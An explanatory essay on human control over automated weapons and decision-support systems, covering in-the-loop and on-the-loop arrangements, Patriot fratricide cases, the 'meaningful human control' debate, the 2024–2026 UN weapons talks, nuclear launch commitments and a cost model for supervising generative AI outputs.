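# Human control over AI in weapons and decision systems, and how long it should be required

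## What it means for a person to be in the loop, on the loop or out of it

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person approves what the system does, or watches it and can stop it. Oversight matters most where the system's output can kill someone or change the course of a life. Armed forces use computers to find targets and sometimes to fire on them, and welfare agencies and banks use computers to score people who apply for benefits or loans. Engineers, lawyers and diplomats describe the person's place in relation to a "loop", the repeated cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out.

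A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves the particular action. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* if nobody approves the system's actions or can intervene while it runs. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), which argues for banning fully autonomous weapons, sorts robotic weapons the same way. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a person intervening in those steps. The term covers both weapons with a person on the loop and weapons with people out of it. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive also counts both kinds as autonomous and, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted, calls those with a person on the loop "human-supervised".

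Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists several weapons of this sort that the United States and other countries fielded decades ago, including the Phalanx gun that protects warships and the Patriot missile system. Most of the long-serving examples defend against airborne threats, and Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, report that at least 89 armed forces have air-defence systems. Air defence is therefore a good example of how the three arrangements work.

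### One battery, three arrangements

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station, several launchers and the vehicles that power and support them, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by a US Army engineering psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes its two modes of operation. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if the operator authorises the shot, so the crew is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it, so the crew is on the loop. The two modes use the same radar, missiles and crew, and a switch changes between them. If the crew left the console with the battery still in automatic mode, they would be out of the loop.

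Now let the radar pick up an incoming object. The figures that follow are invented, but the arithmetic holds for any system of the kind. Suppose an interceptor has to meet the object within 20 seconds of detection to do any good. The computer takes 2 seconds to track and classify the object, and the interceptor takes 8 seconds to reach it. The time left for a person is

W = T − c − f = 20 − 2 − 8 = 10 seconds,

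where T is the total time available, c the computing time and f the interceptor's flight time.

| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The computer proposes a shot and a person orders it | The computer fires while a person watches | The computer fires and nobody is watching |
| If the person does nothing | The battery holds its fire and the object keeps coming | The battery fires | The battery fires |
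| How long the person has | Up to 10 seconds to say yes | Whatever part of the 10 seconds the designers allow before launch, plus the flight time if the crew can abort the missile | None; the last human decision was to switch the battery on |

If the crew doesn't respond, a system with the crew in the loop does not act, while one with the crew on the loop goes ahead. A crew may fail to respond because it is distracted, is unsure what it is looking at, or has lost its radio link. The same lapse can therefore lead to a failure to act when action was needed in the first case, and to a mistaken action in the second.

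Suppose an air-defense crew fails to respond in time to one radar track in five but judges correctly whenever it does respond. Suppose also that five tracks in every hundred are false, meaning a friendly aircraft or an echo. With the crew in the loop, the battery fires only if the crew approves, so it ignores 19 real threats per hundred tracks and never fires at a false one. With the crew on the loop, the battery fires unless the crew objects, so it engages every real threat but also fires at one false track, which may be a friendly aircraft with people aboard. If half the tracks are false, the comparison becomes ten threats ignored against ten wrongful shots, and the case for firing without the crew's approval is much weaker.

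So the better default depends on how cluttered the sky is, and the Patriot's history supports this. Hawley writes that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Little else would have been flying there, and the tolerance for risk was very high. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, among several kinds of aircraft, where misidentification is far more likely. The Army first fielded it with guidance that crews should leave the automatic mode off. Crews turned that mode on against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because those engagements were too fast and complex for a person to take a direct part in.

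A crew can also lose track of which default is in force. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each engagement after that, so they had units leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system would then once again not fire unless a person acted. Later, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers brought to ready. By Hawley's account, the officer only meant to prepare. But with the batteries in automatic mode, only the standby setting had been preventing them from firing, and the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it. The officer had either not known or not remembered that the order would let the launchers fire.

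The wording on a screen can mislead in the same way. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle fifteen seconds from a residential area and requests permission to strike before they reach it. The operator is still deciding when time runs low, and the drone fires without an answer, killing six noncombatants. The request for authorisation suggests that the operator was in the loop, but the operator was actually on the loop because the drone fires when it receives no answer.

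### When there is too little time

In the worked example, a faster object that cuts T to 12 seconds leaves the person 2 seconds. If T falls to 10 seconds, the person has no time left, and keeping them in the loop amounts to having no defence. Several real systems operate close to that limit. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, sends its operator a recommended response a split second after detection, and the operator must decide almost at once whether to fire. Germany's Mantis can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. Its operator "only has to monitor" the process, and Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override. If it did not, the operator was out of the loop despite watching the system.

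Accounts can conflict even about the person's role in a single system. C-RAM is a land-based version of the Phalanx that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2005 to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. According to an Army publication cited by Human Rights Watch, a human operator certifies each target, which would put the operator in the loop. Human Rights Watch also quotes Peter Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, who describes the operator's role as a half-second chance to veto the machine, which few people are willing to use.

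Bode and Watts, who catalogued 28 air-defence systems, think this blurring is general. They use a scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, people deliberate about a specific target before attacking it. At the second, people choose from a list of targets that a program suggests. At the third, the program picks the target and a person must approve the attack. At the fourth, the program picks the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. At the fifth, the program attacks with no human involvement. Bode and Watts class the third level as on the loop, although the definitions above put it in the loop, because the operator only reacts to the program's choice of target. They also observe that at machine speed the third level can turn into the fourth.

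When time is short, a weapon with a person in the loop still holds fire if approval comes too late, whereas one with a person on the loop fires if the veto comes too late. But the person in the loop then has too little time to deliberate as intended before approving. Human Rights Watch deals with a similar problem by counting a weapon as "fully autonomous" if a person is formally on the loop but supervises too little to make a difference.

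### The steps of an attack

So far "the action" has meant the moment of firing. An attack has more parts than that, and the military usually breaks it down into something like six steps:

1. *Find*: a sensor detects that something is there.
2. *Identify*: someone or something works out what it is and whose it is.
3. *Select*: it becomes the target, ahead of other candidates.
4. *Approve*: a person with the authority to do so gives the order.
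5. *Engage*: the weapon applies force.
6. *Assess*: someone or something checks what the weapon hit and whether to fire again.

A person may be present at one of these steps and absent at another. The US Navy describes the Phalanx as performing its own "search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions". That covers nearly every step but not approval. The crew made that decision earlier, when it turned the gun on. South Korea installed the SGR-1, a sentry robot, along its border with the North for testing in 2010. Its heat and motion sensors find a person and alert a command centre. Soldiers there can speak to the person, and they decide whether to fire. An engineering journal reported that the robot also has an automatic mode that operates without the soldiers. The Patriot's radar detects and classifies an object, while the crew adds what it knows from other sources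 and can still abort a missile in flight.

Diplomats and lawyers pay most attention to the "critical functions", which *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes, lists as identifying targets, selecting them and applying force to them. But software can be used at any step, as Bode and Watts point out, and an early step can determine the result of a later one. A person who approves a shot relies on a description of the target. If the radar has labelled a friendly jet as a missile and the operator has no other information, the operator will approve the shot in good faith and the jet will be lost. We therefore learn very little from being told that there is "a human in the loop" unless we also know at which step the person is involved and what they could see.

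### Decision-support systems and decisions about people

Many military systems that now use AI do not fire anything. A *decision-support system* is software that recommends a target, a score or a course of action and leaves the formal decision to a person. It may search drone footage and intercepted messages for likely targets and pass a list to an officer, who orders an attack with an ordinary aircraft. An autonomous weapon applies force as a result of its own processing, whereas a decision-support system's output has no effect until someone acts on it. Formally, such a system always has a person in the loop, but it is unclear how much that person adds, particularly when they have a long list to review and little time.

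The same three arrangements exist in civilian life. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to score claims for fraud risk and flag the high scores. If a caseworker must sign before the agency suspends a payment, the caseworker is in the loop, and the claimant keeps the money if nobody opens the file. If the payment stops on a set date unless the caseworker lifts the flag, the caseworker is on the loop, and the claimant loses the money if nobody opens the file in time. If the payment stops without any caseworker's involvement, people are out of the loop, and the claimant can only appeal afterwards. The caseworker may have weeks to decide, while the battery crew has seconds, but a heavy workload can leave little time for each file. Someone with 200 flagged files to clear in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

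If a bank's software cannot grant a loan until an employee approves it, then, as with the battery, nothing happens unless a person acts, and the applicant goes without the loan. A default of inaction protects people from what the machine might do to them, but it does not help those who need the machine's output to take effect.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Psychologists have measured it in experiments, and it affects all of these settings. The officer orders a strike on someone because their name is on the list, and the caseworker overlooks a fraudulent claim because the software gave it a low score.

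Newer systems built on *generative models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots, raise a further difficulty. A generative model produces text, images or plans by predicting likely continuations of what it has received. A language model learns from enormous quantities of text which words tend to follow which, and further training makes its answers more useful. Likely continuations are often true, but not always. A *hallucination* is a false statement that a generative model presents as fact, such as a court case that never took place or a vehicle in an intelligence summary that appears in none of the underlying reports. Hallucinations are harder to catch than wrong labels on a radar track, because they can be about anything and usually read just like the true sentences around them. Radar labels come from a short list, and a trained operator can learn which ones the radar tends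 to confuse.

### Three duties under the law of war

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whatever the weapon. Three of its duties come up constantly in arguments about human control.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and to attack only the former. This can be easy for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, but it is hard in a town, where a frightened civilian may be mistaken for a threatening combatant. Human Rights Watch argues that telling the two apart requires understanding what the person intends.

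*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule also applies to air defence, since fragments of an intercepted rocket can kill people below. The law provides no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The British organisation Article 36 concluded in a 2013 paper that the point at which harm becomes excessive is a matter of moral judgement and cannot be worked out like a technical problem.

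*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target and choosing a suitable time and weapon. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places this duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer from this wording that humans must exercise judgement over each attack. Trabucco replies that the law does not explicitly require human control, only that a weapon and its use comply with the rules. Much of the legal dispute over autonomous weapons is about which reading is right.

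### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that once a drone could search an area for a type of target and report its findings to a supervisor, it would be "only a small technical step" to let it fire based on its own sensors. The ministry said this would be lawful if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly. But in March 2013 a defence minister told Parliament that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36, an organisation that works to limit the harm weapons cause, contrasted the two statements in a paper released in London on 23 April 2013, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched there.

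Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) welcomes the minister's promise, and takes it to rule out fully autonomous weapons for good, but finds that the words "human control" need elaboration. Even a fully autonomous weapon would have a human being setting some of the parameters of its mission, and the paper holds that this alone is not enough control. The group asked the government to commit itself to *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and it gave three requirements, which it said were not necessarily the only ones:

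- *Information*: the operator and those who plan the attack need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why a particular object has come up as a target, of the aims of the mission, and of the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that setting.
- *Action*: a human operator has to start the attack by a positive act.
- *Accountability*: those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

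The reference to individual attacks matters because, on this account, control stops being meaningful once a weapon goes on to further attacks that each need their own consideration of target, context and effects. One attack may still include several target objects. A battery in automatic mode would have difficulty passing this test. The group acknowledged that ships already carried automatic anti-missile guns, and that the case for their lawfulness rests on the operator's understanding of the sensors and on limits to where and for how long the guns run. It objected that British doctrine did not define those limits.

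Later that year, in a memorandum for diplomats in Geneva, Article 36 (2013) stated that having a person in or on the loop does not by itself ensure meaningful control. Its example was an operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. This operator is in the loop, since nothing happens until they press the button. The loop terms describe who can start or stop an action, while meaningful human control also covers what that person must know and answer for.

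The 2016 paper by Roff and Moyes, who was then managing partner of Article 36, reworked the elements. It called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with the potential for timely intervention, and accountability. The first element is new and concerns the design of the machine. Roff and Moyes allow that where a system runs faster than people can act, the intervention in the third element might come from another system or process instead of a person.

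Trabucco objects to all three of the original elements. In her view, the first adds nothing because commanders already have a legal duty to gather information. The second, positive action, removes the speed that autonomous weapons are bought for. The third, accountability, applies only after the event, so it doesn't affect how the weapon behaves. The objection to accountability is the weakest, since people who expect to face consequences take more care beforehand, as Roff and Moyes observe. The objection to positive action is much stronger. Requiring a positive act for every attack does take time, and whether the delay is acceptable depends on the target. An operator has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile but may have an hour to decide whether to attack a parked vehicle.

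The phrase "meaningful human control" has never had a settled meaning, partly by design. Article 36 (2016) described it as a way to structure a debate, not as its conclusion. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asked whether humans are supposed to control the weapon system, its critical functions or each individual attack. The UN drafting texts of 2025 use a longer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows the human role to vary with the weapon and the setting.

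The British doctrine note also acknowledged that distinction and proportionality would be very hard for software and would probably require some form of artificial intelligence, which the ministry expected in less than 15 years, that is, by 2026. On that view, the human role is needed only until the technology is good enough. Article 36 wanted human control in all circumstances, with no end date. For both weapons and benefits offices, the dispute is therefore about what kind of human role is needed and when, if ever, it may end.

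## The view that human control over force must be permanent

Some governments, lawyers and campaigners believe that humans must always have a role in using force. They think a machine should not decide to kill a person, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. The best-known advocates are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. In *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), the ICRC's head told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control.

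Stop Killer Robots wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict all others, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target humans directly, and restrictions on the rest, Anews reported in November 2026. Neither proposal would require a person to control every shot. Human Rights Watch (2025), which co-founded Stop Killer Robots, agreed in a UN consultation that "absolute human control is not required". All three organisations want human control to be permanent, but they do not require it at every step of every attack.

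*Filling the Empty Box*, a 2019 essay by Amoroso and Tamburrini, a law scholar and a philosopher, groups the reasons for human control under the law of war, accountability and human dignity. A longer version, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, calls all of these arguments deontological, meaning that they rest on duties rather than expected results. Such arguments should hold even if the results change, so it is fair to test them on a machine that makes fewer errors than soldiers do. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers at checkpoints wrongly kill 10 people in every 10,000 encounters with approaching cars, and that a machine at the same checkpoints would wrongly kill 4. Anyone who insists on soldiers there needs a reason that justifies six more deaths per 10,000 encounters.

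### Dignity

The dignity argument holds that anyone deciding whether to kill a person must be able to recognise that person's worth, which takes some understanding of what death means to the person who dies. A machine that matches sensor readings to a profile has no such understanding. On this view, when it selects and kills someone, it treats them as an object, even if they were a lawful target and the shot was accurate. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy they could lawfully shoot, and Amoroso and Tamburrini add that people attacked by a machine lose any chance of appealing to the shared humanity of those on the other side.

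The checkpoint machine's lower error rate does not refute this argument. It spares people whom soldiers would have killed by mistake, but the argument also concerns the people whom the machine correctly identifies as targets and kills.

The usual reply is that other weapons, such as bombs, are just as indifferent to the people they kill. Gunners shelling a trench from several kilometres away never see the men in it, and a mine kills whoever treads on it, perhaps years after the soldier who laid it has left. If a weapon's indifference violates dignity, then most of modern warfare already violates it, and autonomous weapons add nothing new.

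A defender can answer that the gunners decided to shell that trench. They may have decided callously, but they did consider whether to kill the people there. When an autonomous weapon searches for people over a wide area, nobody considers the particular people it kills. I think this answer works for the shell but not for the mine, since whoever lays a mine considers nobody in particular either. A defender may count it as support that most states have renounced anti-personnel mines, but those states objected largely to the harm, since mines go on maiming civilians after a war ends.

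The 1995 international ban on blinding lasers is a better precedent, because greater accuracy would not make a laser designed to blind people any more acceptable. But states objected to the particular injury these lasers cause, and a bullet fired by a machine does the same damage as one fired by a soldier.

The people driving up to the checkpoint would choose the machine if they care most about getting home. A defender of permanent human control can compare the choice with a criminal trial. Few people would give up the right to a human judge for a program that convicted slightly fewer innocent defendants, because they want a person to hear them. The comparison works well when there is time for some kind of hearing, as there may be when a driver gets out with raised hands. It is much weaker for soldiers under bombardment, because nobody hears them whether a human or a machine is in control.

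The dignity argument does not depend on error rates, but the number of lives lost by acting on it does. People can reasonably disagree about whether to accept the loss of six lives in 10,000 encounters, but very few would accept the loss of 600. The argument also covers fewer weapons than its wording suggests. Amoroso and Tamburrini extend it to decisions about property, yet a gun that shoots down an incoming rocket denies nobody's humanity. The argument applies most strongly to weapons that search for people, which the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want to ban outright.

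### Legal judgement

The proportionality rule doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. Suppose ten experienced officers consider whether destroying an ammunition truck justifies the likely deaths of two bystanders, and six of them approve. There is no independent answer to check their judgments against. Engineers could train a machine to agree with the majority more consistently than a typical officer does, and in that sense it would make fewer "errors". But the law requires someone's evaluation, and defenders of human control conclude that a human must make it and answer for it.

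Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument is partly about technology. They hold that researchers would have to solve many profound problems before a weapon could follow the rules on distinction and proportionality as well as a competent and conscientious soldier. They also cite tests in which machine-learning systems made bizarre mistakes that a human operator would easily have noticed. Both claims date from 2019 and concern what machines can do. Neither applies to the imaginary checkpoint machine. The duty to protect civilians may be permanent, but it doesn't follow that only humans will ever be able to fulfil it.

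The version of this view that survives objections rests on whom the law binds. The UN experts' draft of December 2025, discussed below, lists states, parties to a conflict and individuals as the bearers of legal obligations, and expressly excludes machines. Someone must therefore be responsible for the judgement that an attack is proportionate.

But a commander can have a good deal of help and still own the judgement. One who accepts a software estimate of civilian casualties and orders the strike has made a judgement and has to defend it. The rule about whom the law addresses also doesn't settle when the commander must judge. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the judgement made close to the attack. They criticise a Dutch proposal that commanders exercise control mainly in planning, because conditions may change after launch. If a weapon circles for hours looking for targets, a road that was empty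 at noon may be full of families by three. The state would still owe those families care, but none of its people would be in a position to provide it.

This is a serious objection to long searches over towns. It is weaker for a missile that flies for two minutes towards a known radar station, and would be weaker still if the weapon could reliably detect the families and hold its fire. So the argument from legal judgement supports a permanent human decision-maker, but how closely that person must be involved in each attack depends on how quickly the scene changes and what the machine can detect.

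### Responsibility

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Amoroso and Tamburrini list the people a prosecutor might consider: the commander, those overseeing the operation, the manufacturer, the engineers and programmers, and the officials who reviewed the weapon. Each can argue that they played only a limited part in the decision and that the system was unpredictable. International criminal law also requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. If nobody intended or foresaw the killing, or ignored an obvious risk of it, nobody is guilty. The philosopher Robert Sparrow described this accountability gap in 2007.

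Suppose that soldiers at the checkpoints cause ten wrongful deaths, of which three are crimes and seven are honest mistakes, and that a more accurate machine would cause four, all of them unforeseen. The number of deaths for which nobody is to blame falls from seven to four, so in that respect the gap narrows. But the number for which a court could punish someone falls from three to zero. A critic of the argument will say that this is excellent news, because there are three fewer criminal killings. Wars also already produce many deaths without a culprit. In 2003 an officer brought Patriot launchers to ready and so caused the loss of an American F-18. Although this was a human decision, it is still hard to say how much blame he deserved.

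Another reply is that governments can close the gap by law. Under existing rules, a commander who deploys a weapon he knows to be erratic may already be reckless. Governments could go further and make the commander who switches a weapon on liable for whatever it does. But punishing him for something he could not have foreseen would be unfair, and the argument about the gap was itself about fairness. Governments could also make the state pay compensation without proof of fault. This option seems to me the most promising, because it doesn't require anyone to pretend that a person is guilty.

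It is fair to blame people for a killing only if they knew enough to judge it and had the power to prevent it. Human control can meet those conditions, but an operator with half a second to veto a shot has neither the knowledge nor the power. Putting such an operator at the console does not make blame fair, and may only provide someone to prosecute.

### Three roles for a person, and the exceptions

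From these arguments Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles that human control must fulfil if it is to be meaningful:

- *Fail-safe*: it prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians or causing excessive harm to them.
- *Accountability*: it creates the legal conditions for holding someone responsible when the weapon breaks the law.
- *Moral agency*: it ensures that a moral agent, and not an artificial one, decides about people's lives, bodies and property.

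The fail-safe role matters less as machines improve, but the other two would remain. All three call for a person who understands what the system is doing. The authors therefore require a weapon to present information in a form operators can understand and to explain why it proposes a target. They acknowledged in 2019 that the neural networks then in use mostly could not do this, and the longer paper concludes that weapons that cannot do it are incompatible with proper human control. They also want armies to train operators against automation bias.

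No single rule, in their view, suits every weapon. They use Noel Sharkey's five levels, slightly modified, and ask what the weapon's mission is, where it operates and how it works. By default a person must choose the target, either unaided or from a list that a program suggests. States could then agree on exceptions:

| Situation | Least human control that would be acceptable |
|---|---|
| Any weapon, by default | A person chooses the target |
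| Targets that people identified during planning | The program selects and a person approves |
| Places such as deserts or the high seas, with no civilians present | The program selects and a person approves |
| Defence against incoming shells and rockets | The program fires and a person can veto |
| Attack with no human involvement after activation | Never acceptable |

Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or operating in a swarm, count in favour of the stricter default.

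The exceptions follow from the arguments. When Iron Dome or Mantis fires at a rocket, the target is not a person, there is usually little to weigh under the proportionality rule, and the officers who switched the system on can answer for it. But the longer paper concedes in a footnote that some defensive systems must respond in a split second, too fast for humans to react, and might need separate rules. Mantis is close to that limit, so the human veto over it is mostly nominal. A defender of permanent control has to say either that switching the system on was enough control or that soldiers should do without the system. Amoroso and Tamburrini clearly do not want the second outcome.

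### What states have been willing to write down

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. Its 128 parties make these decisions by consensus, so a single government can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts met for 30 days, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The group worked on a "rolling text", a draft set of elements for a possible instrument, which he revised as the talks went on.

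An early version came close to the permanent view. The draft of 8 November 2024, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises it, included a ban on employing weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By the next winter that ban was gone. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of 18 December 2025, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States "should" provide it through measures such as these:

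- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

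The move from a ban to a means of compliance matters because, if human control is there to secure obedience to the law, a government could one day argue that its machines obey the law without it. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks, reported that the Chair also moved the clause from the part of the text on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. A government that wants no new obligations can use that move to argue against the clause.

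The December draft was much firmer on responsibility. It held states and individuals accountable "at all times", because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It did not mention dignity by name. The closest language was a long-standing formula about the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, and a brief reference to "due regard for ethical considerations".

The text became shorter still in the last week of talks. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, had reported Belgium's warning in March about deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree". On 3 September the Chair circulated a new draft. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records him explaining that he had removed one paragraph because some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and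 "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria regretted the loss and said the paragraph dealt with manufacturing. This matches a clause in the December text against states making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The Chair treated the four paragraphs on the human role, then numbered 34 to 37, as one package and took them into an informal evening session.

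The following day he proposed stopping the clock so that the group could finish. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of Saturday, though the official date was Friday 4 September. The table compares the December draft with the adopted report as the Chair, the delegations and Human Rights Watch described it.

| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Report adopted in September 2026 |
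|---|---|---|
| The human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control, needed for compliance with international law, in particular the law of war | "Control and human judgment", needed for compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States shall refrain | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References removed |
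| Review of modified weapons | States should ensure it for significant changes | Left for later talks |
| Responsibility | Stays with states and individuals | Measures on responsibility and accountability kept |

Human Rights Watch also lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the deletions. None of these words is in the December draft, so they must have been added and then deleted during 2026. Their removal directly affects human control, because an operator can hardly judge what a weapon will do if it is neither predictable nor explainable.

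Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states responsible for the cuts. Austria told a preparatory meeting the next week that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it did not name them. The record of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is also an automatic transcript. Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on "control and human judgment" as a critical advance. Russia called human control an important element in obeying the law, but said that each state should decide what form it takes and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

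The adopted phrase, "control and human judgment", may leave governments more room than the old one, because "human" describes only the judgment, and a government might argue that limits built into the weapon provide the control. Italy told the same meeting that the human element is "exercised directly or indirectly". According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that nothing in the text requires constant, direct human control. Every party accepted that lawful use requires human judgment, which is a real achievement after a decade of talks. They did not agree that a machine's decision to kill is wrong in itself, and they cut the few words that suggested it.

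### The two-year mandate

The report went to the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva for five days in November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. By September the count was 76, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, which is a majority but far from consensus. According to Anews, the ICRC pointed to 163 states that had backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly in October. That figure comes from a resolution in a body where all UN members can vote and none can veto, while the count of 76 covers governments that said they would start from the experts' text.

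The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of governmental experts two years, until late 2028, to work out an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that governments at least had a mandate "to elaborate within two years" and that a binding instrument was still possible.

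Press accounts differ on what the countries agreed to. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), a Paraguayan report, describes the 128 countries as opening formal negotiations. But Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, as saying that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that the parties settled on "develop". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, which fits Thöni's account. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both newspapers name the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding text, and ABC Color also names Israel.

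The result is meagre for supporters of permanent human control. The elements agreed in September are not binding, as Panama pointed out, and the same consensus rule will apply to whatever the experts produce by 2028. Armies are already using weapons with autonomous functions on battlefields in Ukraine and elsewhere.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to accepting permanent human control in the case of nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The following month the United States included a related policy in its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under that policy, the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decision to employ nuclear weapons.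 Neither commitment includes a condition for ending it.

The Lima statement is a political declaration with no means of verification, and the American provision states a policy but sets no penalties. The statement also covers only the decision to launch, not the software that might detect an apparent attack or advise on a response, so a president who ordered a launch because of a false warning would still be exercising the human control it calls for.

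The plainest reason for these commitments is the risk of error. One mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and there is no record of real nuclear decisions on which anyone could show that a machine does better than a person. Responsibility may also be a reason, because no government wants to explain that a computer started a nuclear war. Dignity can hardly be one, since nuclear bombs kill as indiscriminately as any weapon.

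## The view that close supervision is needed until AI proves reliable

Some people want a human to approve what AI does only because it still makes too many mistakes. Under *close supervision*, a person checks each consequential output before it takes effect. People who hold this view would let a machine replace a soldier at a checkpoint once it had proved reliable, whereas defenders of permanent control would keep the soldier there even if the machine made fewer errors.

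### The argument in steps

1. Current generative models make mistakes, and nobody can tell in advance which outputs will be wrong.
2. Some of these mistakes kill people or ruin their lives.
3. A competent person who checks each output can stop enough of the mistakes to justify the time it takes.
4. So a person should approve each consequential action.
5. The rule can lapse once the mistakes become rare enough.

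Close supervision is harder to relax when mistakes are unpredictable. If a radar confused aircraft with missiles only in heavy rain, its crew could watch it closely in the rain and relax on clear days. Generative models' mistakes are seldom this predictable. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed a development lead at an aviation software firm who described an "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but users don't know which ones. They therefore have to check all ten.

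Some invented figures show how the conclusion depends on the facts. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to recommend which payments to suspend. Compared with handling a case by hand, the model saves b = $100 of work. A caseworker's check costs c = $20, and a wrongful suspension does h = $2,000 of harm to a family. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong and d the share of those errors that the caseworker catches, here 60%. The agency's average gain per case is

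- b − ph if nobody checks, and
- b − c − p(1 − d)h if the caseworker checks every recommendation.

Handling the case by hand counts as zero, on the simplifying assumption that staff working by hand make no mistakes.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Nobody checks | Caseworker checks each one | Staff work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $80 | $72 | $0 |
| 5% | $0 | $40 | $0 |
| 20% | −$300 | −$80 | $0 |

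With these figures, close supervision is the best choice if the error rate is between about 1.7% and 10%. Below that range, the checks cost more than they save. Above it, so many errors get past the caseworker that the agency should not use the model at all. The range exists only if d, the share of errors that caseworkers catch, is greater than c/b, which is 20% here.

Researchers can test every step of the argument by measuring how often a model errs, how much harm follows and how many errors a supervisor stops. People will disagree about how to value the harm, and a higher value makes the supervision requirement last longer. If a wrongful suspension did $20,000 of harm, the error rate would have to fall below about 0.17% before the requirement could end. The threshold for a wrongful killing would be far lower but still above zero, so anyone who relies on this argument alone has to accept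 that the requirement can end.

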